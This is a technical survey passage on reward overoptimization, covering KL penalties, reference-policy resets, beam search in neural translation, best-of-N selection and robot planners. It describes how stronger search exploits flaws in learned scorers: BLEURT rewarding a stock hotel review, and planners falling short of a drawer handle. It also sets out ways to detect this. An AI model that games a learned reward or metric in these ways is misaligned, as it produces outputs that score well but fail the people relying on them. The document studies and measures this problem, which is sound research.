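The learning rate and the number of updates together limit how far each weight can move during a training run. Adam, the usual optimizer, rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one update. In one set of penalized runs, Ackermann and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for at most 1,000 updates, so a weight could move by only about 0.003. How much such a change affects the outputs depends on the model. Unlike a small KL divergence, a small weight change does not directly limit how much the true reward can change.

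Stopping training early can hide a later decline in accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers and a smaller one for formatting. They divided the test questions into five difficulty levels, based on how well the model did on similar questions before training. After 250 updates without regularization, accuracy had risen at all five levels. Between 250 and 1,000 updates, it changed slightly, rising another 0.9 points at the easiest level and falling 0.9 to 2.3 points at the other four.

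Early stopping can keep a decline out of the results. In their instruction-following experiments, Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run based on its win rate during training and compared the models at those points. This is a reasonable way to choose a model for use, but it can't show how the reward would hold up under further optimization.

### Small steps that add up

The effects of selection at each decision accumulate over an episode. In the peg-insertion task, the robot makes a decision every four time steps in an episode of up to 200, so it can make up to 50 decisions. If selection could shift its hand by 1 millimetre each time, the total shift could be 5 centimetres if the shifts were all in the same direction, or about 7 millimetres if their directions were unrelated. The base policy may steer back towards its original path, or it may continue from the new position and do something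 quite different.

The KL divergence adds up in the same way. Picking the best of 4 candidates adds 0.64 nats if there are no ties, so 50 decisions add about 32 nats. A best-of-N search over whole episodes would need about 180 trillion episodes to reach the same divergence. A search with very few candidates per decision can therefore apply strong optimization pressure over a long task.

Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, show that a capped policy can still change a lot. One of their simulated tasks has 24 distinct solutions, and the base policy could carry out 20 of them with at least 80% success. Only one remained after they trained a residual policy, even though its correction was scaled and bounded and PPO's limit of 0.2 was in force. Overall success rose only from 94% to 98%, so a chart of success would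 have looked nearly flat despite the loss of the other solutions.

The simulator supplied the reward, so this was not overoptimization of a learned reward. Longhini and colleagues suspect that training favoured shorter routes. Small corrections early in an episode may have been enough to determine the robot's route, although the experiment did not test this. In a simpler navigation test, the residual policy kept all four routes after a small change to the goals and two after a larger one. Longhini and colleagues credit the small size of the corrections for preserving these routes, so capping the size can slow the loss of routes even if it doesn't always prevent it.

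### Resetting the reference policy

A KL penalty can also turn into a mere step cap. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy, from which the penalty measures distance, with the current policy. Each round of training then starts with no penalty to pay. If every round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probability of output y by a factor proportional to e^(r(y)/β). After k rounds, the policy is

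π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(k·r(y)/β),

which is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of β/k. The table applies this to the invented example in which the base policy rambles once in a million tries, with β = 0.1 in every round.

| Rounds | Equivalent penalty in a single round | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

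A study that measured KL only from the latest reference would miss how far the policy had moved in total.

The formula suggests that resets should do no better than a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarizing Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model to provide the true reward. They compared a fixed penalty of 0.06 with a penalty of 0.3 combined with a reset every 200 updates. After about 1,200 updates, the proxy scores were similar, as the theory predicts, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets.

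None of the fixed penalties that Ackermann and colleagues tried on a 1-billion-parameter model worked as well as resets. Dividing the original penalty by the round number, while keeping the original reference policy, worked better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets. The researchers think that the latest reference keeps the policy near a good region found in the previous round. Late in each round, after the proxy score had levelled off, the policy became less sensitive to small changes in its weights, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. The formula describes only the final optimum, so it can't capture effects of the path that training takes.

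The benefit was less consistent on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. The table gives win rates against reference answers. The gold model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 nano judged the responses to instructions.

| Task | Model | Fixed penalty | Penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
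| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets can therefore improve true reward even though they loosen the limit on total movement. But these experiments covered only a limited number of rounds, so they don't rule out a later collapse like the one in the invented example.

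### Signs that a cap is binding

A cap is binding if the search would have moved further without it. One sign is that many corrections are at or near the limit. If the components of a residual policy's corrections were spread evenly over the allowed range, 5% would lie in the outermost 5% of it, so a much larger share suggests that the cap determines the size of the corrections. For PPO, the corresponding figure is the share of sampled actions whose probability ratio has passed the clipping limit. This share is always zero with one update per batch, so a zero doesn't mean that training was unrestricted.

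In a neighbourhood search with a fixed step length, every step is at the limit by design, so the final distance from the starting point is more informative than the size of each step. A search that ends close to 1.0 away after ten steps of 0.1 was still moving in much the same direction when it ran out of steps, while one that ends about 0.32 away took steps in mostly unrelated directions.

Another sign that the cap is limiting the search is that the output stops moving farther from its starting point while the learned reward is still rising along the last direction. To check, engineers can move the final output slightly past the cap in that direction and score it again. If the score falls, the search had probably reached a local peak, and the cap made little difference. If the score keeps rising, the cap stopped the search while higher scores were still available. Those scores could reflect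 better outputs or an exploit, and engineers can't tell which from the capped run.

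## When a stronger search changed the verdict

Engineers can check whether a limit on search was hiding a scorer's flaws by running a stronger search against the same scorer. Researchers have done this in machine translation, mathematical reasoning and robot control, and the stronger search sometimes reversed the conclusion drawn from the weaker one.

### Machine translation

The earliest of these cases comes from machine translation, where the score is the translation model's probability for a sentence. Translation systems usually look for a probable sentence by beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the k most probable partial translations at each step (k is the beam width). In older statistical systems, a wider beam typically gave more probable and better translations.

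In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found that widening the beam beyond some point made neural translations worse in almost all of the eight language pairs they tested. That point ranged from a width of 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian). The main cause was that wider beams produced shorter translations. Dividing each translation's score by its length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still dropped beyond that.

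Even a beam of 30 covers only a tiny part of the possible translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation of each sentence. Adding a word always lowers a sentence's probability, so once a partial translation is less probable than the best complete one so far, the search can rule out every sentence that begins with it. This shortcut made exact search possible for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set. The table gives the results in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

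| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation contained no words. Searching with a beam of 100 took ten times as long as with a beam of 10 and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences.

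An invented example shows how beam search misses the empty translation. Suppose that each word of a good 30-word translation has a probability of 0.7, given the words before it, so the whole sentence has a probability of 0.7^30, or about one in 44,000. If the model gives stopping immediately a probability of one in 10,000, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. But at the first step, stopping ranks behind dozens of plausible first words, so a beam of 10 discards it. A good 10-word translation would have a probability of 2.8%, far higher than the empty one. In the experiment, too, the problem was most common in long sentences, and above 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) the most probable translation was nearly always empty.

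*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) offers a similar explanation. A sentence has so many valid translations that each gets very little probability, so a bad output can be the most probable one even if it is unlikely. The paper also found that the most probable output of LLaMA-based language models could be empty, though their most probable non-empty outputs were often good.

Exact search can also count in a score's favour. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne compared the plain score with one divided by sentence length:

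| Score | Beam of 10 | Beam of 30 | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 37.0 | 36.7 | 27.2 |
| Log-probability divided by length | 36.3 | 36.3 | 36.4 |

A team that had tried only the two beam searches would have chosen the plain score, which does much worse under exact search. The flat results in the second row are much stronger evidence than a flat curve from a narrow search, because exact search could reach every translation within the lengths it covered.

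Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, argue that beam search works well because it has a useful bias. They prove that it returns the same output as an exact search would if the score included a very heavy penalty for departing from the most probable next steps. Exact search with a suitable penalty translated about as well as beam search, so some of the score's apparent quality came from the search. They also note that empty translations tend to become less common as models grow, although the share often remains considerable.

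Newer results with wider beams are mixed. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that a beam of 7 helped the NLLB-200 translation model on roughly half of 124 target languages. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), wider beams brought a language model's translations closer to the wording of human ones but barely changed their score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. Neither result shows which translation an exact search would return.

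The score in these experiments is a translation's probability, which was not trained to match judgements of quality. Many reward models also have the opposite bias, towards long answers, so the empty translations don't show what a reward model will overrate. The experiments are still relevant to reward models because they show that a score can look good under a search that usually fails to find its maximum, and that using ten times as much computation may barely change how often the search fails.

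### Learned scores for text

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own probability with a learned reward as ways to score candidates in the same search. Three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions from ten subjects, using beam search over whole reasoning steps. At width k, the search generated k continuations for each of k partial answers and kept the best k of the k² candidates. The table shows the change in accuracy from width 1, where no selection takes place, to width 4.

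| Model | Scored by the model's own confidence | Scored by a learned reward for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

Qwen's curve in the first column was flat because the score carried little useful information. The second column shows that the same search could reach better answers, but not that the learned reward would remain reliable with a wider beam. Dalal and colleagues stopped at a beam width of 4 because one run on a single subject took about a week on one GPU.

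They explain the results with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates, n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)), where Δ is the quality gap between correct and wrong steps and σ is the spread of the scorer's noise. The formula assumes that there is one correct candidate and that all candidates' scores are equally noisy. Under those assumptions, choosing the top score beats choosing at random with any number of candidates. The formula gives roughly the number at which some wrong candidate can be expected to outscore the correct one, so it doesn't explain why Llama and Mistral lost accuracy. A score that systematically favours certain wrong steps could explain the loss. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) points out that a wider beam can hold more overrated wrong steps before it loses the correct path, but that the remaining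 risk accumulates from step to step.

BLEURT is a better example of a learned reward that failed under heavier optimization. It is a neural network trained on human ratings to compare a translation with a reference translation. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained models to translate into English and score well on BLEURT. BLEURT scores rose by more than 10% on all four language pairs, and human evaluators found that the translations conveyed more of the original meaning.

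In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English–German translator to maximize its score from a later version of BLEURT. The BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU dropped to zero. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, the translator produced one of two nearly identical German hotel reviews praising the location and the staff. BLEURT gave one of these reviews 0.83 when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues trace the exploit to the training data, which contained many hotel reviews.

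The two studies used different versions of BLEURT, different training methods and different languages, so they don't isolate the effect of stronger optimization. Yan and colleagues also found no collapse when they trained models to translate into English. Comparing earlier and later stages of their English–German run is cleaner. Before the collapse, scores on BLEURT and two other learned measures had improved, while scores on measures of word overlap had fallen somewhat. Anyone who stopped training at that point could have reported a success. Yan and colleagues warn that improvement on other measures doesn't prove a measure robust, because they may all share a flaw.

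*From Curiosity to Caution* varied only the number of answers that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote for each problem, up to 512. A fixed reward model then chose one. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On harder problems from MATH-500, it peaked at 11.5% and ended at 8.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

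The reward model gave higher scores to long, detailed answers. In one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers to a laundry problem was a long solution that halved the wrong quantity. High-scoring answers also often didn't follow the required format for the final result, so formatting may explain part of the measured drop. The pools still contained many correct answers. When the team subtracted a penalty for unusual answers from the reward model's score, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1%.

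### A robot planner from gentle to hard search

Bakshi and Bose varied the strength of a search while keeping each scorer fixed. Their base policy imitates recorded behaviour. At every time step, a planner works as follows:

1. It takes the actions that the base policy would carry out over the next 20 steps and makes 256 noisy copies of this plan.
2. It simulates each copy and adds up the learned reward along the way.
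3. It gives each copy a weight proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is called the temperature.
4. The robot executes the first action of the weighted average, and the planner starts again.

Gentle search uses λ = 3, so a plan that scores 1 point higher gets only 1.4 times the weight. Hard search uses λ = 0.01, so a plan that scores just 0.05 points higher gets 148 times the weight. As λ approaches zero, the planner becomes best-of-N over plans. In the main experiments, the planner used the true simulator to predict what each plan would do, so bad predictions could not cause a failure.

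The scorers were small neural networks trained on comparisons between pairs of recorded clips. Crowd workers compared the clips of two simulated walkers, and agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For a simulated robot arm, an automatic labeller with deliberately added noise agreed on 86% to 88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some of the arm clips themselves, without seeing the true ranking. As a control, they ran the same planner with the true reward, which they call a perfect scorer.

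The table gives average true return. "No search" means averaging the noisy plans with equal weights.

| Task and labels | No search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Open drawer, 300 human | 852 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Open drawer, 500 synthetic | 852 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
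| Open drawer, 2,000 synthetic | 852 | 899 | 948 | 1,090 |
| Slide plate, 500 synthetic | 1,051 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Slide plate, 2,000 synthetic | 1,051 | 977 | 319 | 1,139 |

On Hopper, the score fell from 575 to 396 under hard search even in the control with a perfect scorer, because the robot tended to fall over later than a 20-step plan could predict. The learned reward therefore does not account for all of Hopper's decline. On the other tasks, hard search with a perfect scorer beat the base policy, so hard search itself did no harm there.

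HalfCheetah also shows the danger of comparing only two settings. Return rose from 233 without search to 480 at an intermediate search strength, then fell to 262 under hard search, so the two endpoints alone would make it look flat. Plotted against the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights, return followed roughly the kind of parabola that Gao and colleagues had fitted for language models. The peak came at about 1.4 nats per decision, which is the KL divergence when a search spreads its weight evenly over the best 61 of 256 plans.

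The drawer task with human labels showed the starkest change. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs under gentle search, with the same return as no search, but in none of the 20 runs under hard search. Yet the scorer trained on these labels matched 97% of held-out labels, more than any other scorer in the study. The 20 runs were not fully independent because one person had supplied all the labels, but hard search did no better with 500 labels from both researchers.

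Bakshi and Bose traced the failure to the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the labeller had marked "can't tell". When they used the true order for all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and the result was the same after they dropped 55 random pairs. When they dropped the "can't tell" pairs instead, hard search never opened the drawer, even with the true order for the rest. High accuracy on clear-cut pairs was not enough, because the planner had to choose among plans that differed only slightly. In a recorded run, the arm went through the pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

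The same scorer looked harmless when a safeguard restricted the planner's search. Bakshi and Bose set the temperature using 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own plans. This method stops the search when the scorer ranks those plans no better than chance. With the human-label scorers, it stopped the search every time, and the robot opened the drawer in all 50 runs. Those successes don't support the scorer, because the safeguard had stopped the search.

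Another planner searched even harder by repeatedly drawing new plans around the best ones found so far. It performed best of all the planners when given the true reward, but worst on the arm tasks when given learned scorers. It failed to slide the plate in all 10 runs, whereas the ordinary planner under hard search had succeeded in 6 of 10 with the same scorers. The stronger planner also added a bonus to plans on which the scorers disagreed, but it still failed without the bonus and with the same computing budget.

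As true return fell, the learned reward for the executed episode rose in some cases and fell in others. With 500 synthetic labels on the drawer task, it rose sharply, as in ordinary overoptimization. With human labels, and on the plate-sliding task, it fell. Bakshi and Bose think the learned reward fell because the planner kept choosing plans that looked good at first but no longer did once it planned again.

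The researchers also tested whether their setup had caused the problem. When the planner used a learned model of the robot's movements instead of the true simulator, hard search still lowered return on both tasks they tried. A scorer that used camera images matched 87% of held-out labels, but under hard search with that scorer, the robot opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

### When more search did no harm

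On one task, opening a window, hard search raised return at every number of labels, from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. Noise in the plans did less damage on this task, and the scorers were good enough to more than make up for it. Most of the states the robot visited were unlike those in the labelled clips, so visiting unfamiliar states did not by itself make the scorer exploitable.

On the drawer task, harder search lowered return with 500 synthetic labels but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000. On the plate task, 2,000 labels were not enough to make hard search safe. The source of the labels also mattered. When Bakshi and Bose collected half of 500 drawer labels from the planner's own attempts, return under hard search was 834, compared with 504 when all the labels came from the original recordings.

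They also tried ordinary best-of-N, with N noisy copies of the base policy's action as candidates. A single noisy action gave a return of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. With a scorer trained on 500 synthetic pairs, best-of-N gave much lower returns from N = 16 onwards, at 530 on the drawer and 375 on the plate. With 2,000 pairs, it beat a single noisy action at every N on both tasks.

On the plate task, 2,000 pairs were enough to train a scorer for best-of-N but not for the planner. The two scorers were trained on different kinds of pairs, so the comparison does not isolate search strength. Still, one scorer passing a best-of-N test does not show that another trained on the same number of labels will work with a planner.

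### Larger pools with a faulty simulator

The nearly flat curve that Khattar and colleagues got from faulty simulators averages over many tasks and three kinds of error: noise in object positions, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, and an arm that responded too strongly. For each candidate action, a simulator predicted the next five control steps, and the score combined progress on the task with a penalty for breaking safety rules.

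Safe completion rose slightly between 1 and 75 candidates, but the harm is clearer in the safety violations. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 10.3% to 4.5% with an error-free simulator, and only to 9.1% with the faulty simulators. The larger pools contained safer actions that the faulty simulators mostly failed to select.

Individual tasks looked much worse. In the soda handover with noisy object positions, success collapsed as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75. When the robot had to place a banana with the weakly responding arm, violations rose from 40% of episodes with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. The robot completed the banana task every time, so the success rate would not have revealed the increase in violations.

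These examples are weak evidence on their own. Khattar and colleagues picked them after seeing the results, and each data point for a single task comes from ten episodes. In the soda example, successes fell from 5 to 1. A difference at least that large would occur about 14% of the time even if the true success rate had not changed. With 60 tasks and three kinds of error, there were 180 chances to find such a difference.

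Khattar and colleagues also reported results from 18 episodes per task for two of the groups they had picked, both with the arm that responded too strongly. In the human-safety group, safe completion fell from 77% with 30 candidates to 64% with 75, similar to the original drop. In the obstacle-avoidance group, the pattern weakened. In both groups, the faulty simulator's own average score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, so neither is a simple case of the learned reward rising while true reward falls.

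Selecting less strictly by score sometimes helped. With 75 candidates and the weakly responding arm, always taking the top score gave 48.7% safe completion, while a random choice weighted towards high scores gave up to 53.0%. Some of this improvement is probably chance, because always taking the top score with an error-free simulator gave only 49.8%.

### How selective the cases are

Of these cases, only the drawer task with human labels goes from a truly flat curve to a collapse. In the translation, GSM8K and BLEURT cases, the weaker search improved results, so the mistake would have been to expect a stronger search to improve them further. On the plate task, the weaker search had already lowered return slightly. The most direct evidence that a stronger search can overturn a flat result therefore comes from one simulated task with labels from two people.

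One clear case refutes the claim that a flat curve guarantees a robust reward, but it can't show how often the inference fails. Most of these researchers were looking for failures, and studies where a stronger search changed nothing are probably less likely to be published. Bakshi and Bose are unusual in listing tasks where they found little or no effect, including pressing a button and two tasks with a robot hand.

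Estimating the failure rate would require a sample of scorers that had all passed a weak test, chosen before anyone knew how they would do on a stronger one. None of these studies used such a sample.

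## What to record in a run that came out flat

The third premise of the argument for robustness is that a fall in true reward would be visible in the data. This premise fails if the study was too small to detect a fall, and the number of trials determines how large a fall could have gone unnoticed. If the engineers stored the candidates and their scores, they can also learn a lot about why the curve was flat without running another search.

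### Four curves from the same candidates

Four averages are worth plotting against N, all from the same pools of candidates:

- the learned reward of the candidate that the search chose
- the true reward of that candidate
- the true reward under oracle selection, which picks the candidate with the highest true reward
- the true reward under random selection from the pool

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, combines the last three into one number, called recovery:

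recovery = (choice − random) / (oracle − random).

Recovery is 100% for a perfect scorer, 0% for one no better than chance and negative for one that does worse than chance. In the best-of-N test that Bakshi and Bose ran on the drawer task, choosing a noisy action at random gave a return of 755, and choosing with a perfect scorer gave 898. The scorer that gave 530 therefore had a recovery of about −160%.

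*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) describes an evaluation that used the learned reward instead of the true reward. In runs that trained a language model with a reward for correct formatting only, the evaluation at first showed an "accuracy" near 100% throughout training, although the model was getting most answers wrong.

The oracle curve takes the most work to record because it requires the true reward of every candidate. With 500 prompts and 256 candidates each, that is 128,000 measurements, though a random subset of the prompts may be enough. On a real robot, engineers can rarely try every candidate from exactly the same situation, so they usually need a simulator for this curve.

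### What the patterns mean

| Learned reward of choice | Oracle selection | True reward of choice | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat, close to the choice | Flat | The pool is exhausted: more samples add nothing that either measure prefers |
| Flat | Rises, or stays well above the choice | Flat | The scorer cannot tell the candidates apart |
| Rises | Flat, close to the choice | Flat | Higher scores exist, but better outputs do not |
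| Rises | Rises, or stays well above the choice | Flat | Selection is following the scorer's errors |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The reward is informative over this range |

The height of the oracle curve matters as well as its slope. If half of all candidates are correct, the oracle picks a correct one almost every time by N = 16, so its curve is nearly flat from there. But a selector stuck at 74% is still making many avoidable mistakes.

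You can learn little about the scorer from an exhausted pool, as in the invented example with the one-in-a-million ramble. A pool is also exhausted only for the range of N tested. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that, with enough candidates, the oracle succeeds on every prompt where a correct answer has any chance of appearing. A prompt that gets a correct answer once in 100,000 samples adds almost nothing to the oracle's success rate at N = 1,000, but it will eventually add a success as N grows.

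The oracle curve shows how much a selector could gain, but overoptimization is a loss, so it helps to add a curve for a selector that always picks the lowest true reward. If that selector would do almost as well as random choice, no scorer could have produced a visible drop in true reward.

Hou's experiments include a clear case of a scorer that cannot distinguish between candidates. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems, and several selectors chose from the same answers. For some selectors, Hou took a correct answer-checker and flipped its verdicts at random. The recovery column is calculated from the accuracies.

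| Selector | Accuracy with 32 candidates | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.9% | 0% |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 1% |
| Answer check, 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | 0% |
| Answer check, 30% flipped | 28.7% | 14% |
| Answer check, 10% flipped | 53.1% | 57% |
| Perfect answer check | 77.2% | 100% |

The format check looks stable if judged by true reward alone, since using it to choose among 32 candidates does no harm. The oracle shows that a good selector could have more than tripled accuracy. About 94% of the model's answers to a separate set of problems had the right format, so most candidates probably tied on the check. The flat result also didn't predict the effect of training. When Hou trained the model on the format check, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 26.0% in one run and to 22.5% in another.

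In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three language models and stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 mathematics problems. As N increased, the learned reward of the chosen answer kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. This is an example of selection that follows errors in the learned reward.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the gap between oracle and choice the generation-verification gap, and tries to close it by combining weak scorers. A large gap does not mean that a better scorer will easily close it. In tests on video questions, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that the gap between the oracle and a simple majority vote did not predict how much selection by a verifier would help.

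### Every N from one pool

A study does not need a new set of samples for each N. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes the standard method, which draws one pool of M candidates per prompt and averages over every possible subset of size N. There is no need to list the subsets. If the candidates are in order from lowest to highest learned reward, candidate i wins in exactly those subsets where the other N − 1 members rank below it. Its weight is therefore

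C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weighted average of true reward is an unbiased estimate for best-of-N. Candidates with tied scores share their combined weight equally.

Suppose four candidates, sorted from lowest to highest score, have true rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The estimated true rewards for N = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the same formula gives the oracle curve when the candidates are sorted by true reward instead.

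The estimate becomes less reliable as N approaches M, because the highest-scoring candidate's weight is N/M. With 256 stored candidates, that candidate has half the weight at N = 128 and all of it at N = 256. The curve at large N, where overoptimization is most likely to appear, therefore depends on very few candidates per prompt. Neighbouring points also share most of their data, so the curve can look smooth even when it is imprecise.

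Schweisthal and colleagues developed a method for studies that measure the true reward of only one random answer per prompt. If there are no ties, weighting each measured answer by the factor derived earlier gives an estimate for best-of-N. That factor is N·u^(N−1), where u is the answer's rank. At N = 64, most answers get almost no weight, so with this weighting alone 1,000 prompts are about as informative as 31. The full method reduces noise by adding a model that predicts true reward and using the measured answers to correct its errors.

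Oracle curves overstate achievable performance when true reward is noisy. Suppose every candidate action has a 50% chance of success, and a simulator with random noise runs each of 16 candidates once. At least one succeeds in 99.998% of pools, so the oracle looks almost perfect, yet repeating the chosen action would succeed only half the time. Shah and Li (2026) study this bias for noisy judges in *Holdout Best-of-N*. They prove that K independent scores per candidate allow an unbiased evaluation only of selectors that use fewer than K scores. If selection uses all K, evaluating the winner with one fresh score removes the bias.

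### How well the scorer ranks the search's own candidates

A flat learned reward is easier to explain if the run's records include the realized distance from the base policy, the number of distinct candidates in each pool, and the number of ties for the top score. In Landesberg's main test, a language-model judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. In 99% of cases, the top-scoring answer tied with at least one other, so the final choice was often random.

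The most useful additional measurement is how often the scorer correctly ranks pairs of the search's own candidates. Accuracy on held-out labels can be a poor substitute. Bakshi and Bose's drawer scorer, trained on 500 synthetic labels, agreed with 88% of held-out labels, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's proposed plans. By contrast, the scorer for Hopper, a walking robot, had a correlation with true reward of only 0.08 per step on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

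If learned and true rewards are jointly Gaussian, a correlation ρ means that the scorer ranks a share

c = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

of pairs correctly. A correlation of 0.07 corresponds to 52% of pairs, barely better than a coin toss, and 0.66 corresponds to 73%.

This correlation, ρ, also predicts how a gentle search changes true return. Bakshi and Bose prove that when d, the square root of the KL divergence, is small, true return changes by about √2 · ρ · σ · d, where σ is the standard deviation of true return across the proposals. The predicted slope was within 6% of the measured slope in 11 of 13 settings.

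The result of a harder search depends on how well the scorer ranks its highest-scoring candidates. A scorer that ranks 255 of 256 candidates perfectly but puts the worst one on top gets 99.2% of pairs right, and best-of-256 still picks the worst candidate. Ranking accuracy should therefore be reported separately for the highest-scoring candidates. It should also be measured in states that the search reached. In every exploited setting except HalfCheetah, Bakshi and Bose's scorers ranked proposals worse in states visited by hard search than in those visited by the base policy.

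These figures help interpret a run where learned reward rises but true reward stays flat. If ranking accuracy is near 50% everywhere, the scorer is adding noise. If it is above 50% overall but below 50% among the top candidates, early gains may be cancelling later losses, and a harder search will probably lower true reward.

A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate of a scorer's accuracy. If it ranks 60 of them correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which corresponds to correlations from 0 to 0.59. The error rate also depends on how ties are counted. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) counts each tied score as half an error when the true rewards differ. A verifier that looked only at the final decision had a 50.4% error rate by this measure, because faithful and unfaithful explanations contained the same decision word. Leaving out the ties could have made that rate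 look much lower.

### What held-out accuracy predicts

Held-out accuracy carries some information. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the results under best-of-N, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But reward models of similar accuracy showed very different overoptimization. With one gold model, true reward hardly fell as the search moved further from the base policy, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

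The same study gives a reason to be cautious about testing on the search's own candidates. When the test answers all came from the language model under optimization, accuracy did not consistently predict the results better. The rank correlation dropped from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, for reinforcement learning. The true quality of the answers being compared mattered more. Comparisons between high-quality and middling answers were the most useful for predicting reinforcement learning results, while those between middling and poor answers were better for best-of-N. The result does not contradict the advice to check the top candidates, because answers sampled from the base model differ from the few that a hard search selects.

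In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) also found that existing benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of optimized policies. They recommend comparing answers that differ in little besides correctness, using many comparisons and drawing answers from a variety of models. They warn against designing a benchmark only to predict overoptimization, because the designs that predicted it best were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance.

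Landesberg identifies another way accuracy can mislead. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across all prompts and answers, but at only 0.27 within a prompt, and recovery was 21%. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and the judge could score those answers low without being able to identify the best one. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four.

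### Why agreement between reward models is not enough

When true reward is expensive, it is tempting to train several reward models and treat their agreement as evidence that they are right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this cannot work without further assumptions. They write each judge's score, apart from a constant for the prompt, as

score = true quality + that judge's error.

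A judge's score is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error, so the scores stay the same if the true quality rises by any amount h and every judge's error falls by h. If three judges each give an answer 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three overrate it by 3. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these cases.

Disagreement measures only the errors that judges do not share. If each of J judges has a shared error with variance V_s and an independent error with variance V_i, then

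- variance of the average score's error = V_s + V_i/J
- expected disagreement = V_i · (J − 1)/J.

With five judges, a shared variance of 1 and an independent variance of 0.25, the error in the average score has a standard deviation of 1.02. The square root of the disagreement is 0.45, so it understates the error by a factor of 2.3. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among five scorers understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8 in their planner experiments. They attribute this to mistakes that the scorers shared because they had learned from the same labels.

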